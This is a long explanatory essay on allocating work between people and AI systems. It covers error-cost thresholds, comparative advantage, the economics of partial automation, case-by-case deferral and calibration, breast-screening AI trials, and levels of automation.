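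The threshold also depends on how common faults are. If 1 case in 100 is a fault, the machine is the better choice once a miss is about 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1 in 10,000 is a fault, a miss has to be about 5,000 times as bad. The same machine, with the same accuracy, could therefore be right for an old plant that breaks down often and wrong for a new one.

Sometimes neither detector is worth having. Without one, the plant would miss all 100 faults but have no false alarms. The person catches 90 of the faults but raises 999 false alarms, so the plant gains only if a miss costs more than about 11 false alarms, and the person's wages raise that threshold.

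The example treats the machine's sensitivity as fixed, but engineers can usually adjust it. A less sensitive setting would raise fewer false alarms and miss more faults. If the machine then missed 6% of faults and raised false alarms in 1% of normal cases, it would be at least as good as the person on both measures, and the cost of a miss would no longer affect the choice. A designer should therefore find the best setting for the costs of misses and false alarms before comparing the machine with a person.

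False alarms may also do more harm as they become more common. Only 1 in 52 of the machine's alarms is real, compared with 1 in 12 of the person's. Operators may start ignoring its alarms, and the plant will then miss far more than 2% of its faults.

Someone still has to decide how much weight to give a miss, and people will disagree. A manager who pays for every interruption may give it less weight than workers who would be standing near the machinery when it failed. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. A designer might, for instance, rule out any arrangement that could lead to a catastrophe, even if it had the best expected value.

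### When machine time is scarce

The comparison so far covers one function at a time and leaves out the other work the machine could be doing. But a machine with limited time can't do everything, even if it outperforms people at everything. Economists deal with this through comparative advantage, best known from David Ricardo's 1817 account of foreign trade. Whoever gives up less other work to do a task has a comparative advantage in it, even if someone else does it better.

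Suppose a firm has a machine that can do either 100 of task A or 20 of task B in an hour, and a person who can do 10 of either. The machine is ten times as fast at A and twice as fast at B. The firm gives up five As for each B the machine does, because the machine could have done those As instead. It gives up only one A for each B the person does. The table shows three ways for the firm to produce 10 Bs in an hour.

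| Arrangement | A completed | B completed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine divides its hour between A and B, person does nothing | 50 | 10 |
| Machine divides its hour between A and B, person does A | 60 | 10 |
| Machine does A, person does B | 100 | 10 |

The firm gets the most work done when the person does B, although the machine is better at it. If the firm gave every function to the better performer, as the simple rule implies, it would complete only half as many As.

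This stops holding once the firm can get more machine time cheaply. A second machine would do the person's 10 Bs in half an hour. If it costs $6 an hour to run, an hour of the person's work saves the firm only $3, so a firm that pays wages of $20 an hour would do better to buy the machine. The person still has a comparative advantage in B, but it's no longer worth a wage that anyone would accept. Software is easy to copy, but every copy needs computer hardware and electricity. As long as those are scarce, people can still have some work that AI does better.

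The argument also fails if there isn't enough work to fill the machine's time. If customers want only 50 As and 10 Bs an hour, the machine can supply them all, and the person's work adds nothing. It fails too if the person's Bs contain so many mistakes that correcting them takes up the machine time they were supposed to save.

Defenders of the rule can account for this case by counting lost work as a cost. The firm loses 100 As for each hour the machine spends on B but only 10 for each hour the person does, so the person produces B at a lower cost. This is consistent with de Winter and Dodou's version, which includes cost in performance. But a designer then needs to know what else the machine could be doing, as well as how the machine and the person score on B.

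### Partial and full automation

Designers can also automate part of a function and leave the rest to people. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) ask when this is cheaper than automating all of it. They note that a firm can often build a fairly good AI system cheaply, but the last few percentage points of accuracy may cost many times more, because each further improvement takes a larger increase in data and computing. The firm may do better to stop at a fairly good system and pay people to do the rest.

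Suppose a company spends $100,000 on staff who inspect its products, and it can choose from three AI systems. The table shows the total cost of the system and the remaining staff, first for one company and then for groups of identical companies that share a system. The totals exclude running costs.

| Price of the system | Labour it saves | One company | Ten companies | A hundred companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
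| No system | 0% | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| $30,000 | 80% | $50,000 | $230,000 | $2,030,000 |
| $60,000 | 95% | $65,000 | $110,000 | $560,000 |
| $150,000 | 100% | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

A single company should buy the cheapest system and keep a fifth of the labour. Ten companies should share the middle system, and a hundred should automate the inspection completely. The performance of the machines and of the people is the same in all three cases, so the answers differ only because the number of users sharing the development cost differs.

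To estimate real costs, Li and colleagues trained image-recognition models in 80 configurations and measured how accuracy changed with the amount of data, the length of training, the size of the model, and the number of categories it had to distinguish. They then had to convert accuracy into working time. For this they used entropy, a measure of uncertainty that grows with the number of possible answers. Psychologists have found that the time people take to make a choice rises in a straight line with its entropy. Li and colleagues therefore assume that AI saves labour in proportion to the uncertainty it removes:

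share of labour saved = (initial uncertainty − uncertainty left by the AI) ÷ (initial uncertainty − uncertainty acceptable in the finished work)

Suppose a zoologist has to identify an animal as one of 500 equally likely species, with no errors allowed. The entropy is then the natural logarithm of the number of possibilities. An AI system that narrows the list to five equally likely species reduces the entropy from about 6.2 to 1.6, so by this formula it has done 74% of the work.

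Simple functions are much easier to automate by this measure. Li and colleagues estimate that a small system saves 80% of the labour on a choice between two categories, but only 35% on a choice among 500. A system with four times the data, five times the training steps and twenty times the model size saves 91% on the first choice and 75% on the second.

They applied the model to 420 visual tasks in American occupations. The usual error rates came from a survey of 3,778 people who knew the jobs. GPT-4o, an AI model, estimated how many visual judgements each task involved, and researchers then checked its estimates. The table shows what share of the pay for visual work firms could save by automating it.

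| Who shares each AI system | Saved through full automation | Saved through partial automation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 2.4% | 8.4% | 10.8% |
| The whole economy | 95.8% | 3.8% | 99.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome and not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this when each firm builds its own system. If the whole economy shares one system for each task, nearly all the savings come from full automation. They treat that case as an upper limit, since firms may do the same task in different ways. Still, sharing within narrowly defined industries is enough to raise the total to 96.7%, and AI companies already sell the same general-purpose models to firms of every kind. (Even with full sharing, the savings come to less than 4% of all American pay, because most work isn't visual.)

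Even when firms in the same narrow industry share AI systems, some functions remain only partly automated. AI could save 24% of airport security screeners' working time, almost all of it through full automation, because screeners mostly sort what they see into a few categories. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on the visual tasks in the study, which involve around 250 categories each. AI could save a little under half of that time, all through partial automation.

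The estimates depend on the cost of adapting an image-recognition model to each task. A firm that can use a general-purpose model without adapting it avoids most of this cost, so the figures for single firms are probably too low for current AI. But the formula may overstate the savings from partial automation, since a zoologist who doesn't trust the list of five species, for example, will look through the other 495 as well.

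Li and colleagues also count only the labour that AI saves, not any benefit from its being more accurate than people. Their model is therefore most useful for functions in which human accuracy is good enough. If a mistake is very expensive, as in the factory that might flood, a firm may have good reason to pay for the last few points of accuracy even though they save almost no labour. In the model, people also do whatever work the AI leaves uncertain, but a designer still has to choose which cases people will see.

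### Reasons to overrule the scores

Pulliam and colleagues let other considerations overrule their chart, which covers people and machines only as components of a control system. They thought one of these considerations, human control, was important enough to write six rules about.

- People keep ultimate control: they set the objectives and can start or stop the process.
- They can override the automatic controls where necessary.
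- They know what the automatic controls are doing and what those controls are meant to achieve.
- The automatic controls register what people do and can take their intentions into account.
- The displays suit the way people behave.
- Operators understand the state of the plant well enough to take over.

The rules about sharing information prevent people and machines from working against each other. Suppose a reactor starts to lose a little coolant, and an automatic device replaces it from the reserves. The operators notice nothing until an alarm sounds. They then try to pump in more coolant from the reserves, not realising that the device has already used them up.

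Pulliam and colleagues make an exception for certain safety systems that operators can't fully control. They regard these systems as under human control too, since designers and regulators decided in advance how they would respond. The exception matters for any fast or dangerous function, because it shows that people can control a machine without operating it in the moment.

Having a person supervise the system doesn't guarantee control either. *Human control of AI systems* describes several weaknesses of human supervision: supervisors lose track of what is happening, changing circumstances upset the planned division of tasks, and people trust the system too much or too little. Supervisors may also concentrate on technical performance and neglect other risks.

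Accountability is another common reason for leaving a task to a person. If a doctor makes a fatal mistake, the family and the courts know whom to question, but they can't sue or punish a machine. Yet a hospital that has a doctor approve a machine's decisions may not gain much accountability. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) offers a way to calculate how much a person contributes to a decision made with a machine's help. If the machine is much better than the person at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones, a sensible person mostly follows it and so has little responsibility for the result, though people rely on it less if they value the possible outcomes differently from its designers. The doctor who signs may therefore take the blame for a decision that the machine in effect made. It would be fairer to hold responsible the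 people who chose the machine and set it up.

Some people also believe they have a right to a human decision on matters such as a loan, a job or a prison sentence. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, includes a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. The best argument for such a right is that someone refused a loan may want to explain circumstances that the application form didn't cover, and to hear the reasons from a person who could change the decision. This argument applies even if the machine makes fewer errors than people do.

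*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) gives a performance-based reason for human authority. In its model, an employee and an AI system both look for the best of several options. If the one with authority finds nothing, it accepts the other's suggestion. Trying harder makes the employee more likely to find a good option, but the employee has less reason to try if the AI will usually decide.

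Suppose the AI finds the best option 60% of the time. The employee's favourite option is worth 90% as much to the employer as the best one, and the employee values the AI's choice half as much as their own. Under a simple assumption about the cost of effort, the model gives these results.

| Arrangement | How often the employee finds an option | Average value to the employer (best option = 100) |
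|---|---|---|
| Employee alone | 60% | 54 |
| AI alone | Not applicable | 60 |
| AI decides, with the employee as a fallback | 24% | 69 |
| Employee decides, with the AI as a fallback | 42% | 73 |

The AI outperforms the employee when each works alone, so under the simple rule the employer would automate the decision. But the employer does better by giving the employee the final say, because the employee then tries harder. This advantage disappears as the AI improves. In this example, the AI should certainly decide once it finds the best option 90% of the time. Athey and colleagues also find that an employer may prefer a less reliable AI system, to keep the employee alert. These results come from a theoretical model, and real employees may care about their work for reasons it leaves out.

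It is better to treat accountability, fairness and control as limits on the choice than to count them as part of performance. If the law requires a human decision, for example, the designer obeys it and applies the rule to everything else. Counting cost as performance already makes the rule hard to refute. Counting these other considerations too would let the rule's defenders answer all these objections, but it would make the rule useless as a guide.

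They can also point out that people often have ways to protect these values without performing the function themselves. A bank can let a machine decide on loans and let rejected applicants appeal to a person with the authority to reverse the decision. A company can accept legal responsibility for its machine's errors. But an appeal gives applicants very little if the reviewer approves nearly everything the machine has decided.

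Where no such arrangement will work, defenders can insist that anyone who overrules the scores should state how much worse the results will be. In the fault detection example, if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, keeping the person is as bad as adding about 4,000 false alarms in every 100,000 cases. A factory might reasonably accept that to keep a skilled operator, but the harm is greater on the roads. If Waymo's record holds, a city that kept human taxi drivers of average safety would have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile as it would with Waymo.

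## Assigning each case instead of the whole task

A machine that outperforms people on average may still do worse on some cases. A designer can let the machine decide most cases and have it pass the others to a person, an approach computer scientists call deferral.

Suppose a machine and a group of people judge the same 1,000 cases. The machine gets 50 wrong and the people get 80 wrong, so under the simple rule the machine would take every case. The table splits the cases by difficulty.

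| Cases | Machine's errors | People's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 700 easy | 7 (1%) | 42 (6%) |
| 300 hard | 43 (14.3%) | 38 (12.7%) |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 80 |

If the machine decides the easy cases and people decide the hard ones, they make 45 errors between them, five fewer than the machine alone. This works only because people do better on the hard cases. If the machine had made 35 errors on the hard cases instead of 43, it would have been better than people at both kinds of case, and dividing them by difficulty would not have helped.

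The sorting also has to be fairly accurate. Suppose people still receive 300 cases, but some of them are easy, and the same number of hard cases stay with the machine. Each swap adds about 0.067 errors on average, so 75 swaps cancel the gain. If more than a quarter of the cases sent to people are easy, automating everything would be better. Picking the 300 cases at random would produce 59 errors.

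### The algorithmic automation problem

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, put the question in this form. They argued that researchers who compared algorithms with doctors had treated automation as all or nothing, when the choice of which cases to automate is a problem in its own right. The designer has a fixed amount of human effort and wants to minimise this total:

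total error = machine's errors on the cases it keeps + people's errors on the other cases, given the effort they spend on each

Deferral is more useful than the example above suggests, because it gives people more time for the hard cases, like the radiologist in Gans's example. The extra effort can mean more minutes spent on a case or more people looking at it. If doctors have time for 1,000 readings and the machine takes 700 of 1,000 cases, each of the remaining 300 can get three readings.

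Raghu and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors use these to detect diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the blood vessels of the retina. It is a leading cause of blindness but is treatable if caught early. Doctors grade each photograph from 1 to 5, and a patient with a grade of 3 or more needs to see a specialist. The researchers trained a neural network to decide whether a patient needs a specialist and tested it on a smaller set that several doctors had graded separately. Doctors had also discussed each photograph in this set and agreed on a grade, which served as the correct answer.

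| Arrangement | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Doctors decide every case | About 5.5% |
| Algorithm decides every case | About 4% |
| Algorithm and doctors each take some of the cases | About 3.5% |

Doctors were more likely than the algorithm to be right on only about 5% of the photographs. Part of the gain came from giving them those photographs, and part from having more doctors look at each photograph the algorithm did not decide. The researchers could also identify a group of photographs, 44% of the total, on which the algorithm made no errors. Even a hospital that considered a machine's mistake far worse than a doctor's would have reason to automate those.

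Raghu and colleagues reused grades that doctors had already given, so no doctor worked under the new arrangement. They also chose the share to automate by trying different values on the test photographs, which probably overstates the result slightly. Their sorting was far from perfect, since the gain was much larger when they sorted the photographs by the true error rates, which nobody would know in practice. They concluded that better sorting might now reduce errors more than further small improvements in diagnosis.

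### How a system learns to defer

Engineers can build such a system in six steps.

1. They train the machine on cases with known answers. It then gives each new case a score, such as 0.9 for "needs a specialist".
2. They convert the scores into probabilities using a fresh set of cases. If 80% of the patients who scored about 0.9 did need a specialist, a score of 0.9 means 80%.
3. They estimate how likely the machine and a person are to be wrong on each case. Raghu and colleagues trained one extra network to predict which photographs doctors would disagree about, and another to predict where the algorithm would disagree with the doctors.
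4. They rank the cases by how much more likely a person is to be wrong than the machine. The machine takes cases from the top of the list.
5. They decide how far down the list the machine should go, either by finding the lowest total error or by counting how many cases people have time for.
6. They test the whole arrangement on cases that played no part in the earlier steps.

A simpler method skips the estimate of human error and defers to a person whenever the machine's score is close to 0.5, where its prediction is least certain. In the eye study this still beat both the doctors and full automation, though by a smaller margin. But cases that are hard for the machine may be just as hard for people, and deferring those only uses up people's time.

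The second step is called calibration. A machine is well calibrated if the events it rates 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Raghu and colleagues note that deep neural networks are often badly calibrated. Suppose people get 88% of cases right, and the machine keeps every case on which it is more than 88% confident. If its confidence is 95% on 200 cases but it gets only 80% of them right, it makes 40 errors where people would have made 24. These errors are hard to discover because the machine never passes those cases to people. A machine with too little confidence sends people cases that it would have decided better.

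Bad calibration does less harm if the machine still ranks the cases correctly by how likely it is to be right. An office that always sends the 30% of cases with the lowest confidence scores to its staff will send the same ones whether those scores are around 60% or 90%. The probabilities themselves have to be right when the designer compares them with people's accuracy to decide who handles each case.

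Anyone with a sample of the machine's scores and the correct answers can recalibrate it. But recalibration only corrects the average at each level of confidence, so it can't fix a particular case where the machine is confident but wrong. It also requires correct answers for cases the machine decided alone, so people have to keep checking a random sample of those cases after the system is in use.

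### Measuring people who have seen the machine's answer

The designer also has to decide what to tell the people who receive the deferred cases. Seeing the machine's estimate will change their accuracy. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) offers a way to account for this in decisions with two possible answers.

Let x be the machine's calibrated probability that the answer is yes. If the machine decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing x. If both kinds of error cost the same, the designer should automate the case when:

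the larger of x and 1 − x is greater than V(x)

(If one kind of error is worse, the designer compares expected losses instead.) The table applies this to estimates from their experiment, in which people judged whether statements were true.

| Probability shown (x) | Machine alone is right | People who see x are right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | Machine |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% | Person |
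| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | Machine |

The participants could have copied the machine's estimate, but they did worse than the machine, mainly because they had too much confidence in their own judgement. If people who saw the estimate weighed all the evidence perfectly, they would never do worse than the machine, and automation would never improve accuracy.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or on how the designer chose their cases. If so, a designer can measure V(x) once, by showing people the machine's estimates, and then predict the results of many arrangements without trying each one.

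Agarwal and colleagues tested these predictions in two stages in 2024. They used about 42,000 statements based on Wikipedia, 65% of which were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, while participants could look things up and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements while they could see the AI's estimate. The researchers used these judgements to calculate V(x) and found that people should decide only when x was between 0.33 and 0.69. In the second stage, a new group made 80,000 judgements under five arrangements.

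| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels: low, middle or high | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
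| People decide everything without the AI's estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%, so dividing the cases was better than leaving them all to the AI. It was also better than having people decide them all with the AI's help, and it took much less of their time. People spent an average of 45 seconds per statement when they decided every case with the exact estimate, and 20 seconds when the AI decided the cases it was confident about, counting those as zero.

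Showing people the AI's estimate on the deferred cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. A small gain makes sense because the AI defers the cases it has little information about, so its estimates for them aren't much help. An organisation could have gained nearly all the benefit by dividing the cases between the AI and people, without showing people the AI's estimates.

All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the result. The largest miss was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements that the AI finds easy are also somewhat easier for people. So their assumption is not quite true, but it was close enough to rank the arrangements.

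The same issue matters more with a newer AI model. GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, assessed 5,000 of the statements, and its answers were combined with the V(x) measured in 2024. Sol alone would get 86.4% right. The best division of the statements between Sol and people would give people 13.9% of them, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people decided every case after seeing Sol's estimates, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

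Even the small gain from deferral is doubtful. A statement that leaves Sol unsure after a web search is probably harder for people than one that left GPT-4o unsure without a search, and we can't tell from the 2024 data how people would do on it. The researchers also examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. A firm that has a current model could reasonably automate this whole task if the alternative is untrained people. It might still make sense to assign some cases to professional fact-checkers, but someone would have to measure their V(x).

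### Breast screening

Breast screening is the best example of case-by-case allocation in use. In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and colleagues discuss any scan that either of them finds suspicious. Screening finds cancer in only about six women per thousand, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal scans. The UK also has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

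Three large studies used AI to sort scans by risk and reduced the human reading of low-risk ones to different degrees. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, AI sent each scan to one or two radiologists, depending on its risk, and helped them find suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

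*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study at 12 German sites. Two radiologists still read every scan, but those who chose to use the AI saw a "normal" tag on the scans it rated least suspicious. As a safety net, if a radiologist called a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed a warning and marked the suspicious area.

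The Spanish trial in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) went furthest, letting AI clear low-risk scans without a radiologist. Two radiologists read the other scans with AI's help. All the women's scans also went through ordinary double reading, so nobody's care depended on the AI alone.

| | MASAI | PRAIM | Spanish trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 105,915 | 461,818 | 31,301 |
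| Radiologists per low-risk scan | One | Two | None |
| Cancers found | 29% more | 18% more (6.7 per 1,000 against 5.7) | 15% more (7.3 per 1,000 against 6.3) |
| Women called back for more tests | No increase in false positives | 2.5% fewer, which could be chance | 15% more |
| Reading workload | 44% less | No direct comparison | 64% less |

The MASAI figures for workload and cancers found come from earlier reports of the trial, which AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* summarises. Those reports did not establish whether the reduced reading had caused some cancers to be missed. The follow-up addresses this by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial set out to show only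 that AI did not raise the rate by 20% or more. It narrowly succeeded, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

Gommers and colleagues also found that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. This is strong evidence for replacing two readings of a low-risk scan with one. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so it doesn't show that a programme can drop the remaining human reading.

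PRAIM gives some idea of what would happen if nobody read the scans that the AI tagged as normal. The AI tagged 262,055 scans this way, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of them, about one in 5,800. Women screened with AI support had 20 such cancers, while the safety net led to 204 diagnoses that radiologists would otherwise have missed. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if the AI had cleared every "normal" scan by itself. Detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls fell by 15%.

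This calculation leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, which only follow-up will reveal. Radiologists may also have looked less carefully at scans with a "normal" tag, on which they spent a median of 16 seconds. They found cancer in about one in 7,700 of these, while colleagues who could not see the tags found it in one in 4,300 of the scans that the AI had rated normal. The gap might have another cause, because radiologists chose when to use the AI and often switched to other software for more suspicious scans. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically in their main results, a step that a randomised trial like MASAI doesn't need.

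Automating the normal scans would also save only about 46% of the reading time, even though they made up 59% of the scans read with AI support. Radiologists spent less time on them, an average of 39 seconds each, compared with 67 seconds for each of the others.

The Spanish trial is the most direct test so far of AI clearing scans alone, and its main drawback is a rise in recalls. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the recall rate as 4.8% with ordinary reading and 5.5% with AI, an increase too large to meet the trial's own standard. But letting the AI clear scans alone can't have caused the increase, because a woman whose scan it clears is never called back. The extra recalls and the extra cancers found must both have come from the scans that radiologists read with the AI's help.

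For every thousand women screened, the programme called back about seven more and found one more cancer. This ratio of recalls to cancers is nearly the same as under ordinary reading, so whether the change is worthwhile depends on how a health service weighs a missed cancer against a false alarm. Recalls and detection rose only with ordinary digital mammography. With tomosynthesis, a kind of three-dimensional X-ray, both stayed about the same, and the workload still fell by 65.5%.

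*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025, concluded that the evidence supported AI as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist. The Spanish result is compatible with keeping radiologists, since they still read the scans on which cancer was likely. A much larger test of AI as a second reader is starting in the UK, where a trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites will use AI in place of the second radiologist (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

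### Allocation that changes over time

A designer can let the division of work between people and a machine change over time. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats an AI system's autonomy as something that can move along a scale from full human control to full automation as conditions change. The most common reasons to adjust it are changes in people's workload and in the machine's results.

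Workload matters because people have limited time. Suppose the office in the first example usually gets 1,000 cases a day, and its staff have time to judge the 300 hard ones properly. One day 1,500 cases arrive, 450 of them hard. If the machine takes the 150 hard cases that the staff have no time for, the office makes 70 errors in total. If the staff hurry through all 450 instead, the office makes more than 70 errors once their error rate on hard cases rises from 12.7% to more than about 13.2%, which would take very little haste. When staff are only slightly more accurate than the machine on hard cases, as they are here, letting the machine keep more cases on busy days is therefore usually safer than asking people to speed up.

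Allocation that depends on results works more like a probation period. Bara (2026) proposes such a system, the Human-AI Integration Framework (*HAIF*), for teams in which professionals and AI work together. It defines several levels of AI autonomy, a formal procedure for deciding what to delegate, and measurable criteria for moving between levels. Bara designed it to fit into Scrum and Kanban, two common ways of organising projects, without adding roles in small teams.

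A team might, for example, check all of an AI system's invoices until the system has processed 300 in a row without a mistake. The team can then be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, and might start checking only one invoice in ten. If an update then raised the error rate to 5%, a team still checking every invoice would find the first mistake after about 20 invoices and let none through. A team checking one in ten would find its first mistake after the system had processed about 200 invoices, and by then about nine other invoices with mistakes would have gone out.

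A team that relaxes its checks will therefore take longer to discover that it should tighten them again. Bara calls a related difficulty the central paradox of adopting AI: as AI becomes more capable, oversight becomes harder to justify, but the consequences of omitting oversight also grow. A team can reduce the problem by returning to full checks whenever the software or the work changes, without waiting for mistakes to appear.

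### When the mix of cases changes

A division of cases can work poorly when new cases differ from the ones engineers used to design it. Suppose a clinic buys a new camera that doesn't affect doctors' accuracy but raises the machine's error rate on easy cases from 1% to 7%. The machine still handles the 700 easy cases and now gets 49 wrong. With the doctors' 38 errors on the hard cases, the total is 87, more than if doctors had decided every case.

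Researchers tested Google's mammography AI in the British health service, first on 115,973 old mammograms from five screening services, where it caught more cancers than the first human reader. They then ran it on new scans at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the new scans differed enough from the old ones that the threshold for calling a scan suspicious had to change. A screening programme that kept the original threshold would have misclassified scans from the first day.

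Results from elsewhere are a poor substitute for such a trial run. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined many studies and found that AI would rank a scan with cancer above one without it about 89% of the time. But its predicted range for a new setting is 73% to 96%, and neither a study's age nor its design explained the variation.

A change in the mix of cases can also overload staff, even when the machine works as well as before. If hard cases rise from 300 to 500 in every 1,000, the staff have two-thirds more work, although the total number of cases hasn't grown.

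### People who see only hard cases

Deferral changes the work of the people who remain, so their old error rates may no longer apply. The doctors in the eye study graded an ordinary mixture of photographs, so their grades can't show how they would perform if they graded only difficult ones all day. Giving repetitive work to a machine can reduce fatigue, but it also takes away the easy cases that gave people a rest. In the first example, the benefit of deferral disappears if people's error rate on hard cases rises from 12.7% to 14.3%.

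People's expectations can also become outdated. In PRAIM, 6.2 women in every 1,000 had cancer, but among the scans that the AI had not tagged as normal, the rate was about 14 in 1,000. A radiologist who reads only those scans but still expects about six cancers per 1,000 may dismiss too many suspicious marks. Designers can address this by telling people the new rate. When Agarwal and colleagues had participants judge only the uncertain statements without the AI's estimates, the researchers told participants that 57% of the statements were true, not the usual 65%.

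Managers may also misread the results. Once the office in the first example divides its cases, the machine gets 1% of its cases wrong and the staff get 12.7% of theirs wrong. Anyone who doesn't know how the office assigns cases will conclude that the staff are more than twelve times as error-prone and that the machine should do everything. If it did, errors would rise from 45 to 50. To compare them fairly, the office needs answers from both on the same cases, so the machine should record an answer for each case it defers, even if nobody uses it.

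Sending people a random sample of easy cases also helps. This gives them some variety, helps them keep their skills, and provides the correct answers that engineers need to recalibrate the machine. In the example, 50 such cases a day would add 2.5 errors if the office acted on people's answers. The office can avoid most of these errors by keeping the machine's answer unless a second person confirms that it is wrong.

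## When people and machines share a task

In hybrid work, a person and a machine both contribute to the same result. For example, a doctor reads an AI model's suggestion before making a diagnosis, or a worker guides a tool while a robot presses it down. This differs from a machine passing hard cases to a person, where only one of them decides each case. The rule doesn't allow for hybrid work, because it only offers a choice between the person and the machine. Some critics have argued since the 1960s that comparing the two is a mistake.

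### Comparable or complementary

By 1963, more than a decade of work since the Fitts list had produced no accepted method of allocating functions between people and machines. The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts on the list but blamed this failure on treating people and machines as comparable, an objection de Winter and Dodou quote. He wrote that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but have "no flexibility whatsoever". In his view, designers should therefore work out how the two complement each other instead of asking which is better.

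Jordan supported this view with a paradox. To compare a person with a machine, an engineer has to describe the person's work exactly, in terms that also apply to machines. An engineer who can do that can also build a machine to do the work, probably better than the person does. Jordan wrote that once the human operator is comparable to a machine in this sense, "we do not really need him any more". Designers who rely on comparison will therefore end up trying to "design the man out of the system".

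Fitts had made nearly the same argument in his 1962 article, but he took it as a challenge to psychologists to explain more of what people do, while Jordan took it as a reason to stop comparing people with machines. In 2009 Peter Hancock added that the comparison separates the two in cases where "the human–machine linkage should be the unit of concern".

De Winter and Dodou accept that theories of complementarity help designers see what they need to consider. But designers can't determine from these theories whether to automate a given function, and the theories are hard to test because it is unclear what result would count against them. De Winter and Dodou also call Jordan's paradox fallacious, because the 1951 study listed human abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. Comparing people with machines therefore did not imply that machines could replace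 them.

That last reply is less convincing now that machines generalise from examples. The paradox has a different weakness, which is that you can compare two translators by judging their translations, without knowing how either of them finds the right phrase. A comparison therefore doesn't provide a design for a machine. Modern AI has restored some of the paradox's force, though, because engineers can train a system to achieve a high score without understanding how people do the work. If someone can score a function easily and reliably, engineers have a good chance of automating it.

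Hancock's point holds up better. Separate scores for a person and a machine may not show how well the two will do together, just as two good singles players may lose at doubles. This version of complementarity is also easy to test by giving the same task to people, to a machine and to both together, as researchers have now done in more than 150 experiments. De Winter and Dodou are still right that "use both" is not a design, because someone has to decide what the person and the machine will each do.

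### Four stages of one job

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a way to describe how people and machines share a task. It splits the task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

Consider two growers who each have to keep a greenhouse watered.

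| Stage | First greenhouse | Second greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensors measure the moisture in the soil | The grower looks at the plants |
| Analysing it | Software predicts when each bed will dry out | The grower estimates how much water they need |
| Deciding | The grower decides when to water | A timer starts the watering on fixed days |
| Acting | The grower opens the valves by hand | The timer opens the valves |

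Both greenhouses could be called half automated, because each has automated two of the four stages, but they fail in opposite ways. If the first grower is ill, the plants dry out even though the software correctly predicts that they will. In a cool, cloudy week, the second grower's timer waters soil that is already wet. Whether either greenhouse is automated depends on which stage is meant.

The degree of automation within a stage also varies. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for decisions in 1978, and *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations* (Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss, 2019) reproduces a later version of it. Here are the levels applied to the decision to water.

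| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | Lists all the possible watering plans |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one plan |
| 5 | Carries out that plan if the grower approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the grower objects within a set time |
| 7 | Waters the plants, then tells the grower |
| 8 | Waters the plants, and tells the grower only if asked |
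| 9 | Waters the plants, and tells the grower only if the program is set to report that kind of event |
| 10 | Waters the plants regardless of the grower |

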